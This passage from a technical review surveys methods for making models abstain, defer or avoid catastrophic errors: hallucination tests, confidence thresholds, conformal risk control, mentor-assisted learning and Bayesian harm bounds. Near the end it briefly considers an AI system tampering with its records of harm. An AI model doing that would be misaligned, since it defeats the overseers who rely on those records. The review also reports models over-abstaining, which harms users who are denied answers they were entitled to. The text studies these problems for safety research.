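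Leading models differ greatly on this measure. On version 1.1 of the test, launched in October 2026, the lowest rates were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. In posts from October and November 2026, Artificial Analysis gave rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both at maximum effort. The net scores of Carbon (54) and Opus 5.5 (48) make it possible to work out the rest of their results:

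| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 50% |
| Questions answered correctly | 59% | 65% |
| Questions answered wrongly | 5% | 17% |
| Wrong answers as a share of right and wrong ones | 7% | 21% |
| Score with no penalty | 59 | 65 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 54 | 48 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 45 | 13 |

Opus 5.5 gives more correct answers, but Carbon is better at abstaining, so Carbon is preferable when the penalty for an error exceeds about half a point.

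Models have improved quickly on this test. When the test launched in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one, so their net scores were below zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Carbon scores 54 on a later version that leaves out questions that had become too easy.

### When one answer has many wordings

A classifier gives each diagnosis one probability, but a language model gives a probability to each string of words, and many strings can express the same answer. Suppose a model answers a question ten times, with "In 1912" four times, "1912" three times, "It was 1912" twice and "1915" once. The entropy of these strings is 1.28, which overstates the uncertainty about the answer because nine of the ten mean the same thing. Grouping them by meaning lowers the entropy to 0.33. Semantic entropy uses this grouping. It is one of several measures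 based on agreement between samples that Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues review in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026).

*Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* explains that a model lacking the relevant knowledge often gives incompatible answers to the same question, which is why checking for agreement is useful. But as with sampled networks, this check can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. The two-answer check by Kalai and colleagues has the same weakness, and between 9% and 20% of the questions still received a wrong answer.

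The other common approach is to prompt the model to assess its own proposed answer. It can output a percentage confidence or classify the answer as true or false. In the second case, the score is the probability the model assigns to "True", known as P(True). Both scores tend to be too high until they are recalibrated on questions with known answers.

Variation in wording also makes grading harder. Terven and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it matched a reference answer exactly, apart from minor formatting differences. A reviewer then checked 150 responses and found 40 that this method had wrongly marked as errors.

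### Whether confidence drives abstention

A model's outputs can contain a good confidence score that doesn't affect whether the model abstains. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested whether confidence affects abstention, using 1,000 SimpleQA questions with four possible answers each. The study first measured four models' confidence without letting them abstain, then added abstention as a fifth option.

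OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly in the first round. In the second round, it abstained on 56.6%. It was as likely to abstain as to answer when its earlier confidence was about 77%. Confidence affected abstention about ten times as much as the question's difficulty or topic did.

To test whether confidence affects abstention, Kumaran and colleagues altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They took the model's average activity on 25 high-confidence questions, subtracted its average on 25 low-confidence ones, and added or subtracted a multiple of this difference while the model processed 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of these questions when its activity was unaltered, 66.5% with the strongest shift towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest shift towards high confidence.

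The intervention clearly controls abstention, but the evidence that it works through confidence is weaker. Kumaran and colleagues chose the two sets of questions by the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining. The difference in activity between the sets may therefore partly reflect a tendency to abstain that is separate from confidence.

A model can use its confidence to decide when to abstain and still abstain on the wrong questions. GPT-4o declined to answer more than half of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest was only 69.1%, up from 63.7%. Its confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.90. If it had answered the same number of questions but chosen them with a simple threshold on that confidence, more than 90% of its answers would probably have been right.

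In the last part of the experiment, the researchers prompted the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only 46%. The same prompt had little effect on Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at thresholds below 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases of the prompt and kept the one that produced the most abstentions at a threshold of 100%.

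### Whether models follow a stated threshold

Such sensitivity to wording makes a high abstention rate hard to interpret. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the effect of the wording from that of the threshold. The main tests used 12 versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from different stages of their training. Moon gave them the scoring rule from Kalai and colleagues, with and without an extra line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain". The table shows the average share of 500 questions on which they abstained:

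| Stated threshold | Without the extra line | With the extra line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 54% |
| 50% | 24% | 93% |
| 75% | 20% | 91% |
| 90% | 19% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75%, adding one line raised abstention by 71 percentage points. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% slightly lowered abstention in both columns, although a higher threshold should never reduce it. With the extra line, abstention was already so high that it had little room to rise. But in four other models that abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions, raising the threshold increased abstention by at most 3.4 points.

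One possible reason is that the models had no usable estimate of their chance of being right. Moon therefore told the model how likely its answer was to be correct and asked whether to give it. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. Two models with 14 billion parameters scored 0.46 and 0.31, but the threshold still made little difference when they had to judge their own answers.

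Training helped only partly. Moon trained one of the models, OLMo 3 7B, to follow thresholds of 50% and 90%. It then answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at a new threshold of 30%, although it should have answered more at the lower threshold. After training on four thresholds, the model correctly answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, with 64% answered at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share answered at 75% back to 93%.

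These results come from small models, but the leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose. The results also depend on what counts as an abstention. For one reasoning model, a language model grader classified 20% of the replies as abstentions, while a search for phrases such as "not sure" in the first sentence identified 1%.

### Training the model or checking its answers

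A developer can also apply the threshold outside the model, letting it answer every question but releasing only the answers whose estimated chance of being right is high enough. Terven and colleagues compared this approach with training the model to abstain, using Alibaba's open model Qwen3-14B. They tested thresholds of 65% and 85% on 2,000 questions from TriviaQA and 500 from NQ-Open.

The simplest filter used the model's P(True), recalibrated on 500 TriviaQA questions. A second version, the selector, used a copy of the model that Terven and colleagues had trained to recognize correct answers, using 8,000 examples. They also trained the answering model itself by reinforcement learning, in which it tries several replies to each question and learns to favour those that score best. A right answer earned 1 − *t*, a wrong one −*t* and an abstention 0, which creates the same threshold as before.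 The table averages the results over both thresholds and, for trained systems, over three training runs:

| | TriviaQA: answered | Errors among answers | Score | NQ-Open: answered | Errors among answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| Best reinforcement learning method | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
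| Recalibrated P(True) | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |

On TriviaQA, the selector and the simple filter both answered about 40% of the questions at the 65% threshold, but the selector's error rate was 16.2%, compared with 23.0% for the filter. At the 85% threshold, the filter answered only 2 of 2,000 questions, while the selector answered 21%, and 11.3% of its answers were wrong.

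Terven and colleagues tried four versions of reinforcement learning, but the differences between them were too inconsistent to show which choices helped. For example, making the reward depend on the stated threshold raised the average score by 0.036, with an interval from −0.022 to 0.084. They point out a weakness in the method that may be relevant. Training compares each reply with the others to the same question, so if the model tries to answer every time, a higher threshold lowers all the rewards equally and the comparison contains no information about the penalty for an error.

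No method beat abstaining on every NQ-Open question, which would have scored zero. The filters had learned their probabilities from TriviaQA, and these were too high for the new questions. Moon also found that an outside threshold calibrated on TriviaQA scored worse than never answering when applied at 75% to questions from another dataset, PopQA. A conformal guarantee would not have prevented this, since it also requires the new questions to resemble the old ones.

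### Stopping partway through reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a long attempt that ends in an error wastes computing time. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, developed a rule for abandoning such attempts early. The reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and *r* for abstaining. *V* is the chance that the final answer will be right, given the question and everything written so far. The model continues as long as *V* is at least *r* and abstains as soon as *V* falls below *r*.

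To estimate *V*, they collected complete solutions, marked each as right or wrong, and trained a small network to predict that mark from the model's internal activity at every point in the solution. A wrong intermediate result doesn't necessarily lead to a low estimate, because the model may still correct it.

They tested the rule on two small open models and two sets of mathematics problems. On OlympiadBench, which has competition problems, Phi-3 solves 16% and Qwen2.5-Math 43%. When each abstained on 90% of the problems, the accuracy on the rest was:

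| | Decision before starting | Decision after 100 tokens | Stopping at any point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 34% | 33% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 69% | 75% | 91% |

The first two columns show the best competing method of each kind. A token is a word or part of a word. Deciding before starting saves the most computation. The new rule achieved 92–95% of that saving at this abstention rate, and 63–86% when the models abstained on only 10% of problems.

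Davidov and colleagues prove that, with perfect estimates of *V*, the rule does at least as well on average as finishing every answer or deciding from the question alone. It can still stop too soon. Suppose abstaining earns 0.5 and a solution has a 40% chance of success, but the next step will reveal whether that chance is 80% or zero, with equal probability. The rule abstains and earns 0.5. Taking one more step and then deciding would earn 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65 on average. The scoring doesn't penalize extra computation, so with perfect estimates, finishing every solution and then deciding whether to abstain would never do worse than the rule. The advantage of stopping early is therefore that it saves computation. The experiments don't measure how much accuracy it loses compared with deciding at the end.

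## Rare and irreversible losses

The scoring rules for language models penalize every wrong answer equally. In practice, a few errors can do thousands of times more harm than the rest, so a low error rate doesn't guarantee a low expected loss.

Suppose a model makes an ordinary error in 5% of cases, with a loss of 1 each time, and a confident error in one case in 20,000, with a loss of 10,000 each time. The ordinary errors add 0.05 to the average loss, and the confident errors add 0.5, ten times as much. Even if an uncertainty threshold removed all the ordinary errors and deferring added no loss, the average loss would fall only from 0.55 to 0.50, because the threshold would not catch the confident errors.

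### Looking for a rare error in test data

A test of ordinary size will probably miss such an error. Among 1,000 labelled cases, there is a 95% chance that it never occurs, and the measured average loss is then about 0.05, well below the true average of 0.55. If it occurs once, the measured average is about 10, which is far too high.

The binomial calculation from an earlier section shows that a hospital needs about 60,000 labelled cases without such an error to certify, at 95% confidence, that it happens at most once in 20,000 cases. Even at that rate, these errors could still add up to 0.5 to the average loss. If no error of size *M* occurs in *n* cases, the limit on what such errors add to the average loss is about 3*M*/*n*, so lowering this limit to 0.05 takes 600,000 cases.

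Conformal risk control needs fewer cases because it limits only the expected loss, but it still needs thousands. With a maximum loss of 10,000 and a target of 0.5, it requires at least 19,999 labelled cases, even if none of them has any loss. Calibration doesn't help much either. A perfectly calibrated model rarely has a large log loss, as an earlier section showed, but even a calibration error of 0.1 percentage points is 20 times the frequency at issue here.

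### Estimating how large the loss could be

A hospital that can't measure the frequency of large losses directly might still learn which inputs make them likely. Barreto, de Castro and colleagues (2026) propose a score for this purpose in *Locus*. The LOCUS score is a high quantile of the estimated distribution of the loss *Z* that a fixed model's prediction will incur on an input, whereas most uncertainty scores describe the spread of possible outcomes.

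The method splits the labelled cases in two. On one half, it trains a loss model that gives an estimated probability *F(z | x)* that the loss on input *x* is at most *z*. On each case in the other half, it computes

$$W_i=F(Z_i\mid x_i),$$

which is the position of the actual loss within its predicted distribution. If the loss model is right, about 90% of these values are below 0.9. If it is too optimistic, more of them are close to 1. To correct for this, LOCUS sorts the *n* values and takes the one in position (1 − *α*)(*n* + 1), rounded up. Call it *t*. The score for a new input is the loss model's *t*-quantile there:

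$$U_\alpha(x)=F^{-1}(t\mid x).$$

With 99 cases and *α* = 0.1, *t* is the 90th smallest value. If that value is 0.96, LOCUS uses the loss model's 96th percentile instead of the 90th. If the loss model predicts exponentially distributed errors with a mean of $20,000 for one house price and $30,000 for another, the scores are about $64,000 and $97,000.

The guarantee is that

$$\mathbb{P}(Z\le U_\alpha(X))\ge 1-\alpha.$$

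The new case is exchangeable with the 99 old ones, so its value of *W* is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, and it is among the lowest 90 at least 90% of the time. This holds however bad the loss model is, but a poor model's score doesn't separate safe inputs from dangerous ones.

The user turns the score into a rule for withholding by choosing the largest acceptable loss, *τ*, and keeping a prediction only if its score is at most *τ*. Any kept prediction with a loss above *τ* also has a loss above its own score, so at most a fraction *α* of all cases are both kept and unacceptably bad. If the loss model becomes accurate as data accumulate, the rule approaches one that keeps a prediction when the chance of an unacceptable loss on that input is at most *α*. This limiting rule is Chow's rule with a loss of 1 for every unacceptable error and a loss of *α* for withholding.

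Like the generalized risk, the guarantee counts bad predictions as a share of all cases, so their share among the kept predictions can be much higher. Barreto and colleagues expect that share to be roughly *α* or less when the loss model is good, and they also prove a high-probability limit on it, but the limit is very loose. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 additional labelled cases, keeps the predictions for 70% of them and finds no unacceptable loss among those. At 95% confidence, the paper's formula gives a limit of 11%. The binomial calculation gives 0.04% for a threshold fixed in advance, and 0.11% if the hospital chooses among 100 thresholds.

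### When a bad fit looks certain

Barreto and colleagues use a simulated curve to illustrate the advantage of modelling the loss. They fit a straight line to data that don't follow one. In some regions, the outcome has low variance but the loss is high because the line is far from the data. Suppose the outcome at some input is always between 49 and 51 and the line predicts 30. The outcome's standard deviation is at most 1, but the error is always about 20.

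Disagreement among models wouldn't reveal this error either, because with enough data all the plausible straight lines are nearly identical. LOCUS can detect the error because it learns from the line's losses on labelled cases.

The same thing can happen with real data. Barreto and colleagues trained a random forest to predict house prices in King County, in the US state of Washington, and treated an error above $70,000 as unacceptable. Four of their examples, in thousands of dollars, are:

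| Predicted price | Actual price | Error | Estimated standard deviation of the price | LOCUS score, *α* = 0.1 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 338 | 150 | 188 | 17 | 189 | Withhold |
| 1,649 | 2,200 | 551 | 104 | 555 | Withhold |
| 218 | 215 | 3 | 77 | 68 | Keep |
| 306 | 319 | 13 | 31 | 67 | Keep |

Any threshold on the standard deviation that keeps the accurate prediction in the third row also keeps the one in the first row, which is wrong by $188,000. The researchers chose these houses to illustrate this problem, so the table doesn't show how often it occurs.

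Their broader test covers 13 datasets. For each, they defined a large loss so that 30% of predictions had one, kept the 70% of predictions with the best scores, and measured what share of those had a large loss. A random score would leave the share at 30%. On the house prices, LOCUS lowered it to about 19%, compared with 27% for an estimate of the outcome's variance. On wave energy data, the best version of LOCUS lowered it to 9%, compared with 23% for the variance estimate.

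Barreto and colleagues overstate the improvement when they call it substantial on every dataset. On the "star" dataset, the four versions of LOCUS scored between 28.6% and 29.3%, and the variance estimate scored 29.0%. The variance estimate was also a weak baseline. It is meant to subtract the square of the average outcome from the average squared outcome, but the researchers trained the networks for both quantities to minimize absolute error, so the networks estimate medians instead of averages. If all the likely outcomes for an input are positive, the median of their squares equals the square of their median, so the estimated variance is zero however widely the outcomes are spread.

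A loss that 30% of predictions incur is also not rare. To estimate the loss that only one case in 20,000 exceeds, LOCUS needs at least 19,999 cases in the half of the data it uses for the correction. With fewer, *t* is 1 and the score is the largest loss possible under the loss model.

### Losses beyond the quantile

A quantile limits how often the loss exceeds some level but not by how much. In the example at the start of this section, 95% of cases have no loss, nearly all the others have a loss of 1, and one in 20,000 has a loss of 10,000. The 99.99th percentile of the loss is therefore 1. A hospital that looked only at this quantile would miss the rare loss of 10,000, which accounts for most of its expected loss.

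Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) addresses this by averaging the losses in the worst tail. In the same example, the worst 1% of cases have an average loss of about 51, and the worst 0.01% have an average of about 5,000. For the worst fraction *q* of cases, CVaR is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}=\min_{s}\Big\{s+\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}[\max(L-s,0)]\Big\},$$

where *L* is the loss and *s* a cutoff. The best cutoff is the quantile at which the tail begins, and the second term adds the average excess over it.

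*Conformal Risk Training* (Yeh, Christianson et al., 2025) uses this formula to extend conformal risk control to the tail. CVaR is a minimum over cutoffs, so any fixed cutoff *s* gives a value at least as high as CVaR. Limiting the average of *s* + max(*L* − *s*, 0)/*q*, which is an ordinary expected loss, therefore limits CVaR too. This new loss never falls when *L* rises, so if a stricter threshold never raises *L*, it never raises the new loss either, and the original proof applies. The user has to choose *s* without looking at the calibration data.

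The difficulty is that the method requires a known maximum loss, and dividing by *q* inflates it. With a maximum of 10,000, a cutoff of 1 and the worst 1% as the tail, the new loss can be as high as 999,901. To guarantee a CVaR of at most 100, about twice the true value, the hospital needs roughly 10,100 labelled cases with no loss above 1. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026), which controls the same measure on a stream of data that an adversary may influence, gives the underlying reason, which is that the events that define the tail are observed least often.

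Sometimes the hospital never observes these losses. A patient might go home after a reassuring prediction and die in another hospital, leaving the first with no record of the death. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) shows that even unlimited data of this kind may not be enough to determine which of two models has the worse tail. Suppose a hospital knows the outcome for only a quarter of its patients, and half of those died. One model predicts survival for everybody and the other predicts death for everybody. If all the patients with unknown outcomes survived, the average 0-1 loss in the worst half of cases is 0.25 for the first model and 1 for the second. If they all died, the figures are reversed, but the hospital's records are the same.

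To get a useful limit, the hospital has to assume something about the missing outcomes. Mansouri assumes that the odds of death differ by at most a factor Γ between patients with known and unknown outcomes whose records are otherwise the same. Suppose a model predicts survival for a group of patients with identical records, and one in 20,000 of those with known outcomes died. If half of the outcomes are unknown and Γ is 5, the overall death rate is between 0.6 and 3 in 20,000. With a loss of 10,000 for each missed death, the worst 1% of cases have an average loss between 30 and 150. More records of the same kind won't narrow this range, and the hospital can't tell from the data whether 5 was the right value for Γ.

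Tracing some of the missing outcomes narrows the range of possible losses. Mansouri proves that, for a fixed model and cutoff, the cheapest way to do this is to start with the cases that narrow the range most per unit of cost. The outcomes of these cases are uncertain and would greatly change the loss. In a test on loan records with some known repayments hidden, recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes this way removed a median of 61% of the range, whereas recovering the same number at random removed 16%.

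### Errors that cannot be undone

Average loss is a sensible target when good results later can make up for an error. Some errors end the process altogether. If each decision has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of getting through 10,000 decisions without one is

$$(1-0.0001)^{10{,}000}\approx 0.37.$$

To have a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe over the same period, the risk per decision must be at most about 1 in 195,000. Certifying this with 95% confidence would take more than 580,000 cases without a catastrophe. If cases can only be labelled by acting and observing the outcome, the test is more likely to cause a catastrophe than the period of use it is meant to protect.

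Most learning algorithms with performance guarantees rely on trying every option. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a learner that can't afford to do this. In each of *T* rounds, the learner sees an input *x* and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows which action the mentor would take. Let *μₜ(x, y)* be the probability that action *y* avoids catastrophe in round *t*, given that none has happened before. The learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is the product of these probabilities, and its regret is

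$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\text{mentor's action})-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\text{learner's action}).$$

If the mentor would get through all the rounds safely with probability 99% and the learner with probability 96%, the regret is 0.03. The aim is for both the regret and the share of rounds in which the learner asks a question to approach zero as *T* grows. This is much stricter than the usual aim in such problems, which is for the *average* regret per round to approach zero. A learner that caused 100 disasters in 10,000 rounds and 1,000 in a million would be improving by the usual standard, because its disaster rate would have fallen from 1% to 0.1%.

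The regret compares the learner with the mentor, so low regret limits the chance of catastrophe only if the mentor is nearly always safe. Human experts make mistakes, as the section on deferral showed. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no such mentor.

The learner never observes the probabilities *μₜ*, since a round without a disaster doesn't reveal how likely one was. It can learn only from the mentor, so it needs some way to apply advice to new inputs. The paper assumes "local generalization", which means that for any two inputs *x* and *x′*,

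$$|\mu_t(x,\text{mentor's action at }x)-\mu_t(x,\text{mentor's action at }x')|\le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

Following the mentor's advice from a similar case therefore adds little risk. For example, if *x* is the size of a spot on an X-ray and *L* is 0.01 per millimetre, treating a 3.1 mm spot as the mentor treated a 3 mm spot adds at most 0.001 to the chance of catastrophe.

### Why asking for help is not always enough

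Even with a perfectly safe mentor and local generalization, a learner that rarely asks for help cannot be guaranteed to avoid catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of rounds in which the learner asks the mentor a question approaches zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1. So in some situations, the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the learner is almost certain to cause one.

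The proof divides the inputs, numbers between 0 and 1, into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly dangerous. Knowing which action is safe in one section doesn't help identify the safe action in any other. Both actions are safe at the borders between sections, which lets the example satisfy local generalization.

With 10,000 sections and *L* = 1, the wrong action has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and a 1 in 40,000 chance on average. Suppose the learner faces a million inputs and asks 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections never receive a question, so the learner has to guess on about 900,000 inputs and gets about half of them wrong. If catastrophes could repeat, the expected number would be 450,000/40,000, or about 11. The chance of avoiding them all is about 1 in 77,000. Yet no single guess is very risky, and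 a test of a few hundred decisions would probably include no catastrophe.

### An algorithm that asks less and less

The positive result requires the mentor's policy to come from a known class that isn't too complicated. It is enough for the class to have a finite VC dimension *d* (the measure of flexibility from the section on unfamiliar inputs) and for the inputs to come from distributions that aren't too concentrated in one place, even if an adversary chooses those distributions.

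The algorithm gives every candidate policy a weight. It asks the mentor for help in a small random share of rounds and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answer. In each round, it draws a policy according to the weights. Before taking that policy's action, it looks for the most similar earlier input on which it asked for help and the mentor took the same action. If none is close enough, it asks the mentor instead.

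The weights limit how often the learner's action differs from the mentor's. The check for similar inputs limits the danger of each difference, because the mentor took that same action in a nearby case. Multiplying the number of differences by the risk of each gives a limit on the regret. For inputs with *n* features, and leaving out constants and other factors, the regret is at most *T*^(−1/(2*n*+1)) and the share of rounds with a question at most *T*^(−1/(4*n*+2)). Both approach zero, but the number of features matters a great deal:

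| Features | Regret after a million rounds | Share of rounds with a question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.06 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% |
| 25 | 0.76 | 87% |

The omitted factors include *d*, *L* and the logarithm of *T*, so the true limits are probably weaker. With 25 features, the number used in the first intensive care experiment, reducing the regret column to 0.1 would take 10⁵¹ rounds. The theorem shows that safe learning with less and less help is possible in principle, but it doesn't give a hospital a usable limit.

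The check for similar inputs would catch some of the confident errors described in the section on unfamiliar inputs. A creatinine value of 88 is far from every value the learner has seen, so the check would trigger a request for help. It wouldn't trigger one for an emergency department X-ray that resembles earlier X-rays without a chest tube, although the chance of fluid is ten times higher. Local generalization fails for that X-ray because the recorded input leaves out something that changes the right action.

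In many settings an action also determines which situations come next. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result to a learner that must earn a reward of up to 1 per round in an environment with no resets. A bad action might ruin all the later rounds and lose up to *T* in reward. But if the total chance of such an action is *r*, the expected loss is only about *rT*, or *r* per round, and the earlier kind of guarantee makes *r* approach zero. This is why it was worth limiting the total risk and not just the average.

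The extension has the same weakness when there are many features. Lost reward and the number of questions both grow as *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)), which is about 530,000 when there are ten features and *T* is a million. The researchers acknowledge that this is barely better than asking every time. They also note that the algorithm must measure similarity perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs.

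### Acting without a mentor

If there is nobody to ask, the learner can still abstain. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study a learner that earns a reward of 0 for abstaining and at most 1 for acting, with no lower limit on the reward for acting. The learner learns nothing from abstaining. They assume that acting is beneficial on a completely familiar input and that the reward for acting changes by at most *L* per unit of distance from that input.

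A learner that always acts in the first round, to see what happens, can provably have infinite expected regret. Suppose the input is at distance 2 with probability 1/2, distance 4 with probability 1/4, distance 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the average distance, so the average is infinite. If the reward falls steadily with distance, the expected loss from that single trial is also infinite.

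If every input is very far from the familiar one, even a cautious learner has no safe way to find out whether acting would be excellent or disastrous. It has to abstain forever and may give up a reward of 1 each time. Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm that acts only within a trusted region around the familiar input, and only where earlier results don't show that acting is harmful. For any fixed distribution of inputs, its average regret approaches zero, although the bound on regret again gets much worse as the number of features grows.

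### Limiting harm by the worst plausible theory

All these methods judge risk by similarity to earlier cases. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) instead consider a list of complete theories of how the world works. Each theory gives a probability of harm for any proposed action. The system starts with a prior probability for each theory and updates it on the data by Bayes' rule. It blocks actions that are too likely to cause harm, without knowing which theory is true.

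Averaging different theories' predictions can hide a danger. Suppose one theory has a posterior probability of 99% and gives an action a 0.1% chance of causing harm, while another has a posterior of 1% and gives it an 80% chance. The weighted average is about 0.9%. If the less likely theory is true, the chance of harm is almost 90 times that average.

Bengio and colleagues therefore look for the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the following holds at every time and for every action:

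$$\text{true probability of harm}\le\frac{\max_i\,[\text{posterior}_i\times\text{harm}_i]}{\delta\times\text{prior of the true theory}}.$$

The proof limits how far the posterior of the true theory can fall. Because that theory generates the data, the inverse of its posterior never rises on average. Suppose its prior is 0.01, so the inverse starts at 100. The inverse can't have more than a 5% chance of ever growing 20-fold, because it would then rise on average. So with at least 95% probability, the posterior never falls below 0.01/20, or 0.0005. The true probability of harm is the true theory's weighted harm divided by its posterior. As long as the posterior stays at or above 0.0005, dividing the largest weighted harm on the list by 0.0005 therefore gives an upper bound on that probability.

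With a prior of 0.01 and a 5% allowance for failure, the bound is therefore 2,000 times the largest weighted harm. An action passes a 1% limit only if every theory's weighted harm is at most 5 in a million. Even if the system is almost sure of the true theory, and that theory gives the action only a 0.1% chance of harm, the bound is about 2, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. More data can lower the weighted harm of false theories, but it doesn't reduce the factor of 2,000.

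The factor depends on the prior of the true theory, which nobody knows, so the system's designers have to assume a minimum for it. A longer list of theories is more likely to include the true one but leaves less prior probability for each. With 1,000 equally likely theories, the factor is 20,000. If the true theory isn't on the list, its prior is zero and the bound doesn't apply.

A tighter version avoids the multiplication. It ranks the theories from highest to lowest posterior and calls a theory plausible if its posterior is at least *α* times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If *α* is below *δ* times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* the true theory is always in the plausible set. When it is, the highest probability of harm under any theory in the set is a valid upper limit on the true probability of harm.

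To compare the methods, suppose there are two theories. The leading one gives an action a 0.1% chance of harm, and its rival has the remaining posterior probability. The prior of the true theory is at least 0.01, *δ* is 0.05 and *α* is 0.0004:

| Posterior of the rival | Harm it predicts | Average prediction | Weighted bound | Worst plausible theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.1% | Above 100% | 0.1% |
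| 0.001 | 90% | 0.19% | Above 100% | 90% |
| 0.0001 | 90% | 0.11% | Above 100% | 0.1% |

The tighter version gives a useful answer in two of the three cases. In the middle row, a theory with a posterior probability of one in a thousand is enough to block the action. This may be reasonable if the harm is irreversible, but a long list of theories may nearly always include one that fits the data tolerably well and predicts disaster.

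### How cautious the system becomes

Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds in a simulated game with ten actions and up to 25 rounds. Each action has ten features that are either 0 or 1, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features earn a reward. There are 1,024 possible lists, and the system starts by treating them as equally likely. If the reward in a round exceeds a certain level, the game "explodes" and ends, so the player has to seek high rewards without exceeding that level.

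With a small *α*, the system rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With *α* near 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a system that averaged the theories' predictions, sometimes with more explosions and sometimes with fewer.

The guarantee applies only at the cautious end of this range, where *α* is low. The true list has a prior of about 1/1,024, so keeping the chance of failure to 5% requires an *α* below 0.00005. Once *α* is above about 0.001, there is no guarantee. The bound still exceeded the true risk more often than the theorem requires, but at high values of *α* it did so mostly for safe actions, and the system usually underestimated the risk of dangerous ones.

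Knowing the risk exactly doesn't prevent catastrophe if the limit per action is too loose. In one comparison, a system that knew the true theory and blocked any action with more than a 10% chance of an explosion still had a high rate of explosions. If every action had exactly that risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 rounds would be 93%. A 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 10,000 decisions requires a limit of about 5 in a million per decision, as calculated earlier. With a factor of 2,000, the weighted harm of every theory would have to be below 3 in a billion.

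Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe actions. They also consider a system that might tamper with the records of harm. A theory that predicts actual harm and one that predicts recorded harm fit the data equally well until the records stop matching the actual harm. If *α* is small enough, both theories remain in the plausible set, so the system can avoid tampering when the first theory predicts that tampering would be harmful.

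The guarantees also assume that the system computes its posterior exactly, which is infeasible for a realistic list of theories. A neural network could estimate the posterior, but its errors matter most for the unlikely theories on which the bound depends. If the network gave the true theory a posterior of 0.0001 instead of the correct 0.001, the system in the table would drop that theory from the plausible set and allow an action with a 90% chance of harm.
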